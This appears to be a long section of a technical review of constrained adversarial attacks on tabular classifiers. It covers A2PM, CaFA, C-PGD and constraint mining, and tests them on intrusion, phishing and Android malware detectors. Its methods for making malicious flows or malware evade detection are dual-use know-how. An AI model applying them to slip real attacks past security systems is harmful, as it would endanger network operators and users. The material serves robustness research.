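CaFA chooses the fixed rows, or reference rows, by how many other rows pass the resulting test. This excludes client 4 but cannot distinguish client 1 from client 6. Fixing client 6 gives the test that two previous contacts imply failure. All six clients pass, but only because no one else had two contacts. A reference row with rare values can therefore score well even though the data provide little evidence about whether its test is true.

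### Choosing which rules to keep

Combining 5,000 rules with every row of the bank training set would give nearly 200 million tests, too many to check during an attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore rank the rules and keep the best. They draw a sample of 3,000 training rows, shortlist 10,000 rules by succinctness, and score each shortlisted rule with a weighted sum of four measures:

- Succinctness favours short rules. A rule's score is the shortest possible length divided by its own length, so if length is the number of predicates, a two-predicate rule scores 0.5.
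- Coverage favours rules that many pairs come close to violating, because such pairs put the rule to a real test.
- Pair violation is the share of pairs that break the rule.
- Sample violation is the share of rows involved in at least one violation.

Chu and colleagues defined a rule's coverage as the average weight of the pairs that obey it, where a pair that satisfies k of the rule's m predicates has weight (k + 1)/m. In the bank client example, 28 pairs obey the rule ¬(same contacts ∧ different outcome). Of these, 26 satisfy one predicate and have weight 1, while two satisfy neither and have weight 0.5, so the coverage is 27/28, or 0.96.

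Such a ranking can put useful rules at the top. When Chu and colleagues gave coverage a weight of 0.6 and succinctness 0.4, the 20 highest-ranked rules for the tax data included every rule the experts had written. Neither measure achieved this alone, because succinctness favoured short rules that happened to hold in the sample, such as "first name determines gender", and coverage favoured needlessly long ones.

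The ranking in CaFA still depends on human judgement, because Ben-Tov and colleagues set the four weights by inspecting the rankings that different values produced. They also tried settings from 100 rules with one reference row each to 7,000 rules with 500 each, which gives 3.5 million tests. More tests exclude more impossible rows but also more genuine ones, since a row has to pass all of them. They used 5,000 rules with one reference row each for most experiments, which gave the best balance on the bank data.

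### Comparing each feature only with itself

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of predicates, so to keep mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues allow only predicates that compare a feature with the same feature in the other row. With this restriction, the 11 features of the bank data give 50 predicates. Eleven columns could give 2,772 by the formula of Chu and colleagues, which allows every comparison between any two values in a pair of rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues also argue that most comparisons between different features, such as a client's age and the length of a phone call, are meaningless.

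Some real constraints compare two columns of the same row, which CaFA's predicates cannot state directly. In stock-market data, for example, Chu and colleagues found the rule that a share's opening price cannot exceed its highest price of the day.

Even with unrestricted predicates, a denial constraint of this kind cannot express a limit on a sum, because it compares one value with another and cannot add two values. In the phishing data, for example, the percentage of empty links on a page and the percentage of links to other sites can add up to at most 100.

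Reference rows can approximate the rule that the two percentages add up to at most 100%. Suppose a reference page has 50% empty links and 50% links to other sites. Testing that a page does not exceed 50% on both correctly rejects a page with 60% of each, but accepts one with 60% and 45%, which add up to 105%. Further reference pages, such as one with 60% and 40%, would each exclude more of the impossible combinations, but CaFA's usual setting keeps only one reference row per rule.

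FastADC may also discard the underlying rule before CaFA can fix any reference row. Applied to two pages, the rule requires that neither has higher percentages of both kinds of link than the other. A page with 20% of each and a page with 10% of each violate it, and such pairs are probably common. Ben-Tov and colleagues inspected the mined rules and found that they missed subtle dependencies between link percentages but captured the simpler relation between the length of a web address and its number of digits.

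### Newer discovery algorithms

Most of the denial constraints that current algorithms find may be false. Martin, de Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why False Denial Constraints are Discovered*, attribute this to the usual definition of a valid constraint and propose a stricter one. In their tests of leading algorithms, the share of false constraints was rarely below 95%. The constraints that met the stricter definition were all true, and they included some that experts had missed.

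The 95% figure does not apply directly to CaFA, which ranks the rules and uses only their single-row tests. As the bank example shows, a false rule about two rows can still give a true test of a single row. But it can also give a false one, so better mining could improve the attack, as Ben-Tov and colleagues expected.

*Discovering Approximate Denial Constraints in Large Databases* (Martin, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIMA, an algorithm that uses the stricter definition. LIMA estimates from small samples whether a rule holds. It handles more rows and columns than earlier algorithms, and the share of its rules that are correct is several orders of magnitude higher.

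*EviDC* (Zhou, Han and Wan, 2026) updates an existing set of rules when new rows arrive, without mining the whole table again. Its algorithm arranges the rules in a tree of predicates and stops examining a pair of rows once the pair can no longer violate any rule. The rules allow no exceptions, so a malformed new row can invalidate a correct rule, which the algorithm then tries to replace with narrower versions.

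## Learning value ranges, correlations and dependencies between features

Mining logical rules soon becomes impractical as the number of columns grows, but simpler statistics take much less computation. A program can find the range of every column in one pass over the data and measure the correlation between every pair of columns, even in a table with thousands of columns. Several research groups have used such statistics to constrain attacks on models that detect network intrusions or Android malware.

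### Ranges observed in each class

Alongside their logical rules, Sheatsley and colleagues learned a limit for every feature in every class. A numerical feature must stay between the smallest and largest values in that class, and a categorical feature must take one of the categories that occur in the class. The attack must respect these limits both while it searches for an adversarial row and during repair.

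The logical rules exclude flows that cannot exist, and the value ranges are meant to keep a malicious flow malicious. Analysts often cannot replay the altered traffic to check this, so Sheatsley and colleagues argue instead that an altered flow still behaves like its original class if each of its feature values has already occurred in that class.

Their example is the packet rate, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the data, distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) flows, which flood a target with traffic, have rates between about 0.75 and 1.0, as do some benign flows. An attack that disguises a DDoS flow as benign is therefore allowed to change the flow's rate only within that range. Without this limit, the attack could lower the rate to 0.1, and the flow might no longer flood its target.

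A row can stay within every range and still fail as an attack, because each range covers only one feature. For example, the highest packet rate and the longest duration may both occur in the class but never in the same flow. The ranges can also exclude attacks that would work, especially in small classes. If a class has n recorded flows and no tied values, the next flow has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside a given feature's range, which is 2% for 99 flows and 50% for three. Sheatsley and colleagues checked their ranges by hand.

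### Adaptative perturbation patterns

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduced A2PM, the attack that later did best in the experiment by Silva and colleagues. A2PM learns ranges and permitted combinations of values separately for each class, then makes random changes within them until the model misclassifies the row or further attempts stop helping.

For measurements, A2PM uses an interval pattern. If a feature runs from m to M in the class, the size of the change is

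(M − m) · ε,

where ε is a random number, normally between 0.1 and 0.3. A2PM adds or subtracts this amount at random and clips the result to the range. With a range of 0.75 to 1.0 and ε = 0.2, the change is 0.05, so a packet rate of 0.97 becomes either 0.92 or 1.0.

If the data arrive in batches, A2PM can update each limit to a weighted average of the old limit and the newest batch's limit. The updated range may exclude values that occurred in the data. For instance, if the minimum was 10 in the first batch and 20 in the second, equal weights give a new minimum of 15, which excludes the observed value of 10.

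For categorical features, A2PM uses a combination pattern, which records every combination of values that occurs in the class. It alters a row by replacing the current combination with another recorded one, so, like the strictest logical rules, it allows only combinations already in the data. An analyst can lock some features, and A2PM then uses only combinations that match the row's values for those features. In one DDoS flow, for example, it kept the protocol and changed the connection state and history together, from an incomplete connection with a bad checksum to a connection attempt with the usual opening packet.

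The permitted values come from the data, but a person decides which columns hold integers, which features to combine and which to lock. Vitorino and colleagues locked the port and protocol in both their datasets, and the service in one, so that each flow would remain compatible with its type of attack.

A2PM was tested against two detectors, a neural network and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), using about a million flows each from an office network (CIC-IDS2017) and internet-connected devices (IoT-23). On the office traffic, both detectors started with an accuracy above 99%. One round of changes aimed at making malicious flows look benign lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the neural network and 33 for the random forest, and after 50 rounds both had very low accuracy. On the device traffic, the neural network's accuracy didn't fall below 50% until round 43,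 and the random forest's levelled off at about 86%.

These results depend heavily on the number of rounds, which makes them hard to compare with later work. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) allowed A2PM 30 attempts, and *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15.

Vitorino and colleagues also tried adversarial training, adding one altered copy of each malicious flow, with its correct label, to the training data. On the office traffic, the random forest kept its accuracy of 99.91% through all 50 rounds of the attack aimed at the benign class. Since A2PM produced both the training copies and the attack, the result does not show how the detector would perform against other attacks.

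The adversarial attack learned its patterns from the 30% of flows set aside for testing. The office data contains only 11 flows from the Heartbleed attack, so about three were available to learn from. With so few examples, a genuine new Heartbleed flow would have an even chance of falling outside the learned range of any given measurement.

### Checking an altered flow

To assess realism, Vitorino and colleagues examined one randomly chosen flow from each dataset. Two attacks designed for images, JSMA and OnePixel, produced obvious contradictions. JSMA, for example, assigned a single flow to both port 80 and port 88. The researchers judged the A2PM versions to be valid traffic.

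However, the altered flow from the office network breaks a relation constraint. The flow is part of a Slowloris attack, which ties up a web server by holding many connections open. A flow's duration multiplied by its packet rate should equal its duration divided by the mean gap between packets, plus one, because both give the number of packets.

| | Original flow | A2PM version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 s | 119.0 s |
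| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Packets implied by the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets implied by the gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

No flow can have the values in the last column. The interval pattern changed the three measurements independently, and each stayed within its own range. If many of the altered flows have the same fault, the reported drops in accuracy are larger than an attacker could achieve.

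Excluding such rows requires constraints computed from several columns at once. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write each constraint as g(x) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function of the row, including a ratio or product of features. They also propose a procedure for learning constraints from data. Their attack looks for a single change that works on many rows and adds a penalty to the objective whenever the change breaks a constraint. Its feasible success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method's, depending on the dataset.

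### Declared and learned limits in the 2026 network study

Silva and colleagues specified most of their constraints themselves rather than learning them from data. For the constrained versions of HopSkipJump and a similar method, Boundary Attack, they specified that the byte count is an integer and that the protocol and connection state are categories. The drop in HopSkipJump's success under these constraints is therefore not evidence about learned constraints.

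Only A2PM learned its limits from the data, using the 1,000 flows under attack, and the researchers still specified which categories to combine and how far the measurements could move. A2PM passed off 84.5% of 737 malicious flows as benign, compared with 48.3% for constrained HopSkipJump and 12.2% for constrained Boundary Attack. It took 0.16 seconds, while the other two took several minutes. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of learned limits, because the three methods also search in different ways.

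Declared and learned limits differed on rare categories. Constrained HopSkipJump gave some flows connection states that none of the 1,000 original flows had. A2PM cannot do this, because it uses only recorded combinations. But the table has columns for those states, so they may well be possible, and 1,000 flows may be too few to learn the full set of states.

The study also discounts altered rows that lie too far from the originals, using a threshold calculated partly from the data:

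threshold = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features.

C is the number of categorical features, and switching one category counts as a distance of 2. With two categorical features, the first term is 4, and the medians added less than 0.1. An attack can therefore change both the protocol and the connection state without exceeding the threshold, even if the new values cannot occur together.

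### Correlations between pairs of features

*Exploring data correlation between feature pairs for generating constraint-based adversarial examples* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used correlations to guide an attack on an intrusion detector. It defined four kinds of relation between two features: strict linear, approximate linear, addition boundary and zero multiplication. Judging by the names, the third seems to limit the sum of two features and the fourth to require at least one of them to be zero.

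The method builds a constraint matrix from Pearson correlations, which measure how strongly two features are linearly related. It then multiplies this matrix, entry by entry, by a matrix of gradient signs. The result sets the direction each feature moves, so the changes follow the correlations and the row needs no later repair.

The baseline was IFGSM, a gradient attack similar to PGD. A filter based on the correlations rejected nearly all the rows IFGSM produced. The new method succeeded in 99% of attacks on a neural network, and its rows also fooled other common classifiers 94% of the time on average. Because the filter and the attack relied on the same kinds of correlation, a row that passes the filter follows the patterns in the data but may not be traffic that anyone could send.

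### Grouping Android features with an optimum-path forest

Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with RealAEs*, learned dependencies between features of Android apps and used them to train malware detectors. The final version of the study is a chapter of Bostani's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (2025). The main detector, DREBIN, uses yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or contains a certain call to the Android system. The researchers kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features and learned the dependencies from about 122,000 apps.

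For every pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)).

Here n₁₁ is the number of apps with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only the first or only the second. If φ = 1, the two features always appear together, and the method treats this as a perfect dependency. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and the calculation took more than 10 hours on a workstation.

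An optimum-path forest algorithm then finds weaker dependencies by grouping the features. It treats the features as points in a network and labels each connection with the φ of the two features it joins. From each set of features with φ above 0.9, it picks one at random as a prototype, the starting point of a group. A path is as strong as its weakest connection, and each feature joins the group whose prototype it can reach by the strongest path.

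Suppose feature X has φ = 0.6 with prototype Q and φ = 0.5 with prototype P. X also has φ = 0.7 with feature Y, which has φ = 0.8 with P. The path from P through Y to X has strength 0.7, so X joins P's group even though its direct correlation with Q is higher than with P. A group can therefore contain features that are only weakly correlated with each other.

The attack can only add features to an app. Whenever it adds one, the method also adds all of that feature's perfect partners and whichever other member of its group helps the attack most. All of these additions must fit within the attack's budget. If the features are counts, a regression model estimates suitable values for the added ones.

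### Co-occurrence and requirements

All these methods treat patterns in the data as limits on which inputs are possible. When they learn dependencies between features, they assume that features which usually appear together must always do so. For example, many Android apps request permission to use the internet together with permission to check the network's status, because advertising code often uses both. However, Android lets an app request either permission alone.

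Two features can also have a low correlation even when one requires the other. Bostani gives the example of SmsManager, a system component for sending text messages, and the SEND_SMS permission. An app needs the permission to send messages through SmsManager, but it can request the permission without using SmsManager. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 apps request the permission and 100 of those use SmsManager. Every app that uses SmsManager also requests the permission, yet φ is only 0.30, because 900 apps have the permission alone. If an attack adds SmsManager, the method may pair it with another member of its group and leave out the permission.

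The study partly tests the learned dependencies using PiAttack, an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. PiAttack inserts code from benign apps into malware, so the features it adds come from real code. On average, 73.8% of these features satisfied the learned dependencies, compared with 44.6% of those added by PGD, which ignored the dependencies. The dependencies therefore carry information about real apps, but about a quarter of the features from real code violated them.

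Bostani and colleagues also used the dependencies to detect adversarial apps, flagging any app in which fewer than 92% of the features satisfied them. This check caught 97.5%, 95.2% and 75.4% of the adversarial examples from three attacks that ignore the dependencies, with false alarm rates of 4% to 7%.

### Retraining a malware detector within the learned limits

The researchers used the dependencies mainly for adversarial training. They trained neural-network versions of four detectors on rows generated by PGD, with and without the learned dependencies. They also tested an existing defence that lets some features change more than others. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on malware altered by PiAttack, averaged over five training runs.

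| Detector | PGD with a size limit only | Different limits per feature | Learned dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 83.4% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| DroidAPIMiner | 25.4% | 43.3% | 59.9% |
| RAMDA | 53.5% | 62.4% | 73.5% |
| R-PackDroid | 20.4% | 25.4% | 28.5% |

Without adversarial training, DREBIN scored 51.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered apps stayed at about 96% in every case. The gain was smallest for R-PackDroid, the only one of the four whose features are counts.

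PiAttack is a favourable test for this defence because it inserts pieces of existing code. Features that occur together in benign apps therefore tend to be added together, much as they appear in the training rows. An attacker who writes new code need not follow those patterns.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained a simpler, linear version of DREBIN on different sets of adversarial rows. They then attacked it with PiAttack, first using only the pieces of code available during retraining and then all the pieces they had collected.

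| Rows added | Retraining time | Accuracy, same code | Accuracy, all code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real apps altered by PiAttack | 31 hours | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| 500 rows with learned dependencies | 4 minutes | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| 500 rows without them | 3 minutes | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| About 10,000 rows with learned dependencies | 26 minutes | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| About 10,000 rows without them | 16 minutes | 85.4% | 37.4% |

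The study's headline result is a 77.9-point improvement over retraining on real altered apps, but it comes from using about 10,000 altered rows against 500 real apps. With 500 of each, the improvement is 15.8 points. Comparing rows generated with and without the dependencies shows their effect more clearly. They add 6 points with 500 rows and 45.5 points with about 10,000. The larger set is practical only because altering a row takes less than a second, while PiAttack needs almost four minutes to alter an app.

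The researchers also tested the neural-network DREBIN on apps released between 2020 and 2022, which were newer than the training data. The version trained with learned dependencies still did best against attack, at 80.2%. On unaltered apps, however, its accuracy fell to 85.2%, below the undefended detector's 89.1%. Bostani notes that correlations may change as apps change, and suggests updating them with new data or adding expert knowledge.

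## Repairing adversarial examples to satisfy learned rules

A2PM and the Android method apply their learned limits while altering a row. Attacks that use mined rules usually alter the row until the model misclassifies it, then repair it if it breaks any rule. Sheatsley et al. and Ben-Tov et al. both built attacks of this kind but drew opposite conclusions about how much the rules protect a model.

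### How a solver repairs a row

The attack first checks the altered row against every learned rule. If the row breaks any, the attack frees some features to change again and holds the rest at their adversarial values. A solver then searches for values of the free features that satisfy all the rules. If no such values exist, the attack can free more features or give up on the row.

Suppose an attack has changed an SSH flow from TCP to UDP, and the model now misclassifies it. The learned rules are "TCP, or DNS/NTP" and "UDP, or SSH/DNS", and the altered row breaks the first. If the attack lets the solver change the protocol but not the service, the only solution is TCP, which restores the original flow and undoes the attack. If it lets the solver change the service but not the protocol, the solver can return either DNS or NTP. The model might misclassify only one of these two flows, and the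 solver can't tell which because it never runs the model. Both solutions also replace the SSH session with another service, so the repaired row may satisfy the rules but be useless to the attacker.

### Repair with a fixed number of free features

Sheatsley and colleagues used the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm (DPLL), a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of clauses. DPLL gives one free feature a value, simplifies the clauses and moves on to the next feature. If only one value can still satisfy a clause, DPLL assigns it immediately, as with TCP in the example. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another value.

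Their attack frees at most 20% of the features, which is two features in both datasets. A larger share would give the solver more combinations to try, but it would also lengthen the search and make the repair more likely to undo the misclassification.

The attack chooses which features to free by counting how many clauses each feature's current value satisfies on its own, then freeing the features with the lowest counts. Replacing a value that satisfies few clauses breaks few of them and may satisfy others. If each clause names one value per column, each value of a column with n values appears in 1/n of the candidate clauses. The attack therefore tends to free columns with many values, which also give the solver more options.

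For measurements, DPLL chooses a bin, and the attack moves the value to the nearest edge of that bin. For example, if the value is 0.60 and DPLL chooses the bin from 0.25 to 0.50, the attack changes the value to 0.50.

Sheatsley and colleagues first tried to enforce the rules at every step of the attack. In some cases this confined the search to small, separate regions around the original row, which they call "archipelagos". Repairing only at the end lets the attack pass through rows that break the rules before it reaches one that can be repaired to satisfy them.

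### Repair with a search for the fewest free features

CaFA, the system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, uses Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic and can therefore work with numeric values directly, without bins. CaFA gives Z3 one formula containing the mined rules, the type and range of every feature, and a limit on how far the repair may move each value. Any row that Z3 returns satisfies all three.

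CaFA orders features as the earlier attack does, by how few rules each one satisfies. Sheatsley and colleagues call the features that satisfy the fewest rules the most constrained, but Ben-Tov and colleagues call the same features the least constrained.

CaFA uses a binary search to find the smallest number of free features that allows a repair, up to half of all features. For a row with 10 features, it might try three first, then fewer if Z3 finds a solution and more if it doesn't. The search works because CaFA frees the features in a fixed order, so any repair that is possible with three free features is still possible with four. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that both the ordering and the binary search reduced the number of features changed during repair, which helped preserve the misclassification.

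Solving is the slowest part of CaFA, although the whole attack took about as long per row as ordinary PGD. Ben-Tov and colleagues think it may still be too slow for adversarial training, which would run the attack on every batch of training rows. They suggest that a faster repair could require a row to satisfy most of the rules instead of all, or take the misclassification into account while solving.

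### Why changing few features helps

If every original row satisfies the rules, the solver can always repair a row in which the attack changed only two features by freeing those two. At worst, it restores their original values, but it may find others that keep the misclassification. If the attack changed all 10 features and the solver may free only two, repair is possible only if the other eight adversarial values are already compatible with one another, which they often are not.

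PGD tends to change every feature a little, so Sheatsley and colleagues designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). At each step, CSP uses the model's gradients to estimate which feature most influences the prediction, and changes only that feature. After 10 steps, at most 10% of the CSP rows broke the learned rules, compared with nearly 60% of the PGD rows. DPLL repaired almost all the CSP rows but failed on about 40% of the PGD rows from the phishing data.

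CaFA perturbs rows with TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables. TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integers and switches whole categories, so its rows satisfy the structure constraints throughout. In the main experiments, no numeric feature could change by more than 1/30 of its range. An optional extension, CWL0, runs TabPGD repeatedly and, after each run, freezes the feature that contributes least to the attack.

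On the phishing data, CWL0 reduced the average number of changed features from 5.5 to 2.1 among the successful rows. It also raised the share of all altered rows that satisfied the denial constraints before any repair from 19% to 50%, even though it does not use the rules. The original row usually satisfies the relations between its features, and an attack that changes fewer features disturbs fewer of those relations.

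### Adding a penalty to the attack's loss

An attack can also take the rules into account while it searches. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced C-PGD, which assigns each rule ω a penalty that is zero or negative if the row satisfies the rule and positive if it does not. For the rule that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, the penalty could be the number of digits minus the number of characters. An address of 15 characters with 20 digits would then have a penalty of 5. C-PGD searches for a row that maximises

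L(x, y) − λ · Σ max(0, penalty(x, ω)),

where L is the model's loss, the sum runs over all the rules, and λ sets how much violations count. The study had first tried running PGD and then a solver, and turned to penalties when that combination failed to produce valid adversarial rows.

The penalty steers the search towards rows that are both misclassified and compliant, whereas a solver searches only for compliant rows. But it does not guarantee compliance, because the attack may increase the loss enough to outweigh the penalty for a small violation. It also requires rules whose violations can be measured by degree, since a penalty that shows only whether a rule is broken provides no useful gradient.

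*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) suggests that C-PGD may also get stuck among invalid rows, because it does not check compliance between steps. Its own method, CAPGD, repairs the row after every step, an approach Sheatsley and colleagues abandoned. CAPGD also adds momentum to the steps and starts from both the original row and a random one nearby, which may make it less likely to get stuck.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) refines altered rows with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into realistic data in small steps. The refined rows' constraint violation, measured as a sum of squares over six relation constraints, was about a tenth of the next-best method's, while the attacked model's accuracy was about the same as under PGD. A low sum means the rows nearly complied, but a row that narrowly breaks a rule can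 still be impossible.

Simpler repairs are more common than penalties or general-purpose solvers. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 14 of the 19 studies with explicit rules use some form of projection, three use penalties and two use solvers.

### The first results with learned rules

Sheatsley and colleagues tested PGD and CSP on their network and phishing data. Each step moved a measurement by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or switched a category. After more than 10 steps of PGD, at least 60% of its rows broke the learned rules on both datasets, with a high of 82%. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy on the phishing data. From this, they concluded that domains with constraints are inherently more robust.

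In its reported accuracy, the study counts a row as correctly classified either when the model classifies the repaired row correctly or when DPLL cannot repair the row.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary of the earlier results separates failed repairs from repaired rows that the model classified correctly. For PGD on the phishing data, they report that 60% of the rows complied after DPLL repair and that 60% were both compliant and misclassified. By these figures, the model misclassified every row that DPLL repaired, and its 40% accuracy came entirely from failed repairs. With CSP, 60% of the rows were also both compliant and misclassified, but every repair succeeded and the model classified 40% of the repaired rows correctly.

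A failed repair is weak evidence of robustness. It shows that DPLL could not fix that row by changing two features, but a different attack might have found another row that satisfied the learned rules and was misclassified.

### CaFA under the same kind of rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing experiment with single-value clauses from their own version of Valiant's algorithm. They report the feasible success rate, the share of attacked rows that end up both misclassified and compliant. In the table below, CaFA is TabPGD with CWL0, followed by repair.

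| Attack | Compliant after repair | Feasible success | Feasible success without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 100% | 87.6% | 77.7% |
| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 100% | 67.1% | 3.3% |
| PGD, their reconstruction of the earlier attack | 89.4% | 32.4% | 2.8% |
| PGD, as originally reported | 60% | 60% | not reported |
| CSP, as originally reported | 100% | 60% | not reported |

CaFA succeeded on 77.7% of the rows before any repair, so most of its success came from how it alters rows. Tuned PGD's success depended almost entirely on repair.

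CaFA's advantage was larger on the other two datasets. On the bank-marketing data, CaFA reached 87.8%, compared with 26.9% for PGD. On Adult, a table of census records for predicting whether a person has a high income, CaFA reached 83.2%, compared with 51.2% for PGD.

On the bank data, PGD scored 54.3% without repair and only half as much with it. Repair should not reduce feasible success if it leaves compliant rows unchanged, so the two runs probably differed in some other setting.

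### CaFA under denial constraints

In the main experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked an ordinary neural network under their 5,000 mined denial constraints, using 1,000 test rows at a time and averaging three runs. They ran each attack with and without access to the constraints, but judged feasibility by the constraints in both cases. The runs without access represent an attacker who has no data to mine for constraints.

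The comparison includes C-PGD and MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies a set of candidate rows and keeps the best. MoEvA2 also treats violations as a penalty, but needs only the model's output probabilities, not gradients. The table gives the feasible success rate without and then with access to the rules. C-PGD without the rules is the same as PGD.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
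|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then repair | 0.3% → 2.3% | 4.9% → 14.1% | 3.5% → 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 0.3% → 3.4% | 4.9% → 10.9% | 3.5% → 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 38.7% → 43.5% | 8.4% → 8.8% | 18.4% → 20.5% |
| TabPGD, then repair | 19.3% → 67.0% | 9.9% → 28.4% | 16.3% → 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then repair | 47.4% → 58.5% | 16.0% → 27.3% | 20.4% → 32.4% |

Repair helped TabPGD most, though it also made some attacks fail. On the phishing data, repair raised the share of compliant rows from 19% to 88% and lowered the share of misclassified rows from nearly 100% to 79%.

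On Adult, 46% of the TabPGD rows still broke at least one rule after repair, even though Z3 could change up to half of the features. This is partly because the denial constraints allow exceptions. About 15% of the unaltered Adult test rows already break at least one of the 5,000 constraints, so an attack on one of those rows also has to correct an existing violation.

Changing few features was a clear advantage only when the attacker had no access to the rules. After repair, plain TabPGD did better than CWL0 on the phishing data and about equally well on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that CWL0 keeps only the changes the attack needs, which may leave the row barely misclassified, so a small repair can reverse the prediction.

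The table does not show whether repair is better than a penalty. C-PGD ran with a very loose limit on the size of its changes and without TabPGD's handling of integers and categories, so the penalty may contribute little to its low scores. Comparing C-PGD with PGD followed by repair is fairer, because both methods build on PGD. C-PGD did better on Adult and slightly better on the phishing data, while PGD with repair did better on the bank data.

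Ben-Tov and colleagues also attacked TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. With access to the rules, TabPGD with CWL0 had the highest feasible success rate on all three datasets: 44.1% on phishing, 17.6% on the bank data and 43.7% on Adult. Without that access, MoEvA2 did better on phishing and Adult.

### Whether learned constraints make models robust

A rule can only remove options from an attacker. Against the best possible attack of a given size, adding rules can therefore never make a model less robust, and the dispute is about how much protection they add. The answer depends heavily on the attack, as the figures of Ben-Tov and colleagues for the phishing data show:

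| Attack | Misclassified, no rules | Feasible success, Valiant-type rules | Feasible success, denial constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 67.1% | 2.3% |
| TabPGD | 99.8% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 94.0% | 87.6% | 58.5% |

The Valiant-type rules stop a third of the attacks made with PGD but only about 6% of those made with TabPGD and CWL0. The denial constraints stop 98% of attacks with PGD and 33% with TabPGD. The PGD settings may differ between columns, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Most of the apparent protection comes from PGD being poorly suited to tabular data, and a better attack than TabPGD might reduce the remaining protection.

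Measuring the minimum protection, as Sheatsley and colleagues set out to do, requires both permissive rules and an attack that finds most of the rows that are misclassified and comply with the rules. PGD followed by a two-feature repair evidently misses many of these rows.

The headline comparison, 87.6% against 60%, is less informative than it looks, because the two studies differ in many ways besides the attack:

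- **Code.** The earlier code was not public, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote their own version of its PGD attack. It reached only 32.4%, about half the published figure, which means they did not reproduce the original experiment.
- **Rules.** They binned measurements with k-means instead of OPTICS, so the two attacks faced different rules. They also mined only the training rows, while Sheatsley and colleagues used the full dataset.
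- **Repair budget.** CaFA could free five of the 10 phishing features, and the earlier attack only two.
- **Class ranges.** Sheatsley and colleagues also kept each value within the range of its original class. CaFA's limits on single features do not depend on the class.
- **Model.** The earlier phishing detector had one hidden layer of 20 units, and the later one had five layers of 128.

The comparison between CaFA and tuned PGD avoids most of these problems, because both attacked the same detector under the same rules and could repair every row. The 20-point difference between them comes from the attack and is the better evidence that the earlier study overstated the protection.

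This evidence concerns two sets of learned rules, and both contain errors. The single-value clauses accept many impossible rows, and the denial constraints reject some genuine ones.

### Attacks on kernel machines

CaFA has since become a tool for comparing types of model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used it to test whether kernel machines withstand attack better than neural networks. A kernel machine classifies a row by its similarity to the training rows:

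f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

K measures the similarity between the new row x and the training row xᵢ, and αᵢ is a learned weight. The study tested two versions on tabular data. Kernel ridge regression (KRR) chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty that discourages overfitting. A recursive feature machine (RFM) also learns which features should count most in the similarity, by measuring how strongly its predictions respond to each one.

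The next table gives accuracy after the full attack, including repair under mined denial constraints. The budget is the largest change allowed to a numeric feature, as a share of that feature's range.

| Dataset | Budget | Neural network | KRR | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | no attack | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| | 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| | 0.03 | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| | 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
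| Bank | no attack | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| | 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| | 0.03 | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| | 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult | no attack | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| | 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| | 0.03 | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |
| | 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

The study concludes that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank data and less robust on Adult, but the results on the first two datasets are mixed. On the phishing data, only the RFM was clearly ahead of the neural network, while KRR was behind it at the two smaller budgets. On the bank data, KRR was ahead at every budget, but the RFM was behind at the two smaller ones. The neural network beat both on Adult, which was the only dataset in the study, including the image datasets, where kernel machines did worse.

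These accuracies count only the rows that comply with the rules, so each figure may describe a different set of rows. This probably explains some otherwise puzzling results. For instance, KRR's accuracy on the phishing data rose from 31.1% to 36.8% when the attacker's budget tripled. On the bank data, the neural network's accuracy before repair was higher under the smallest attack than under no attack.

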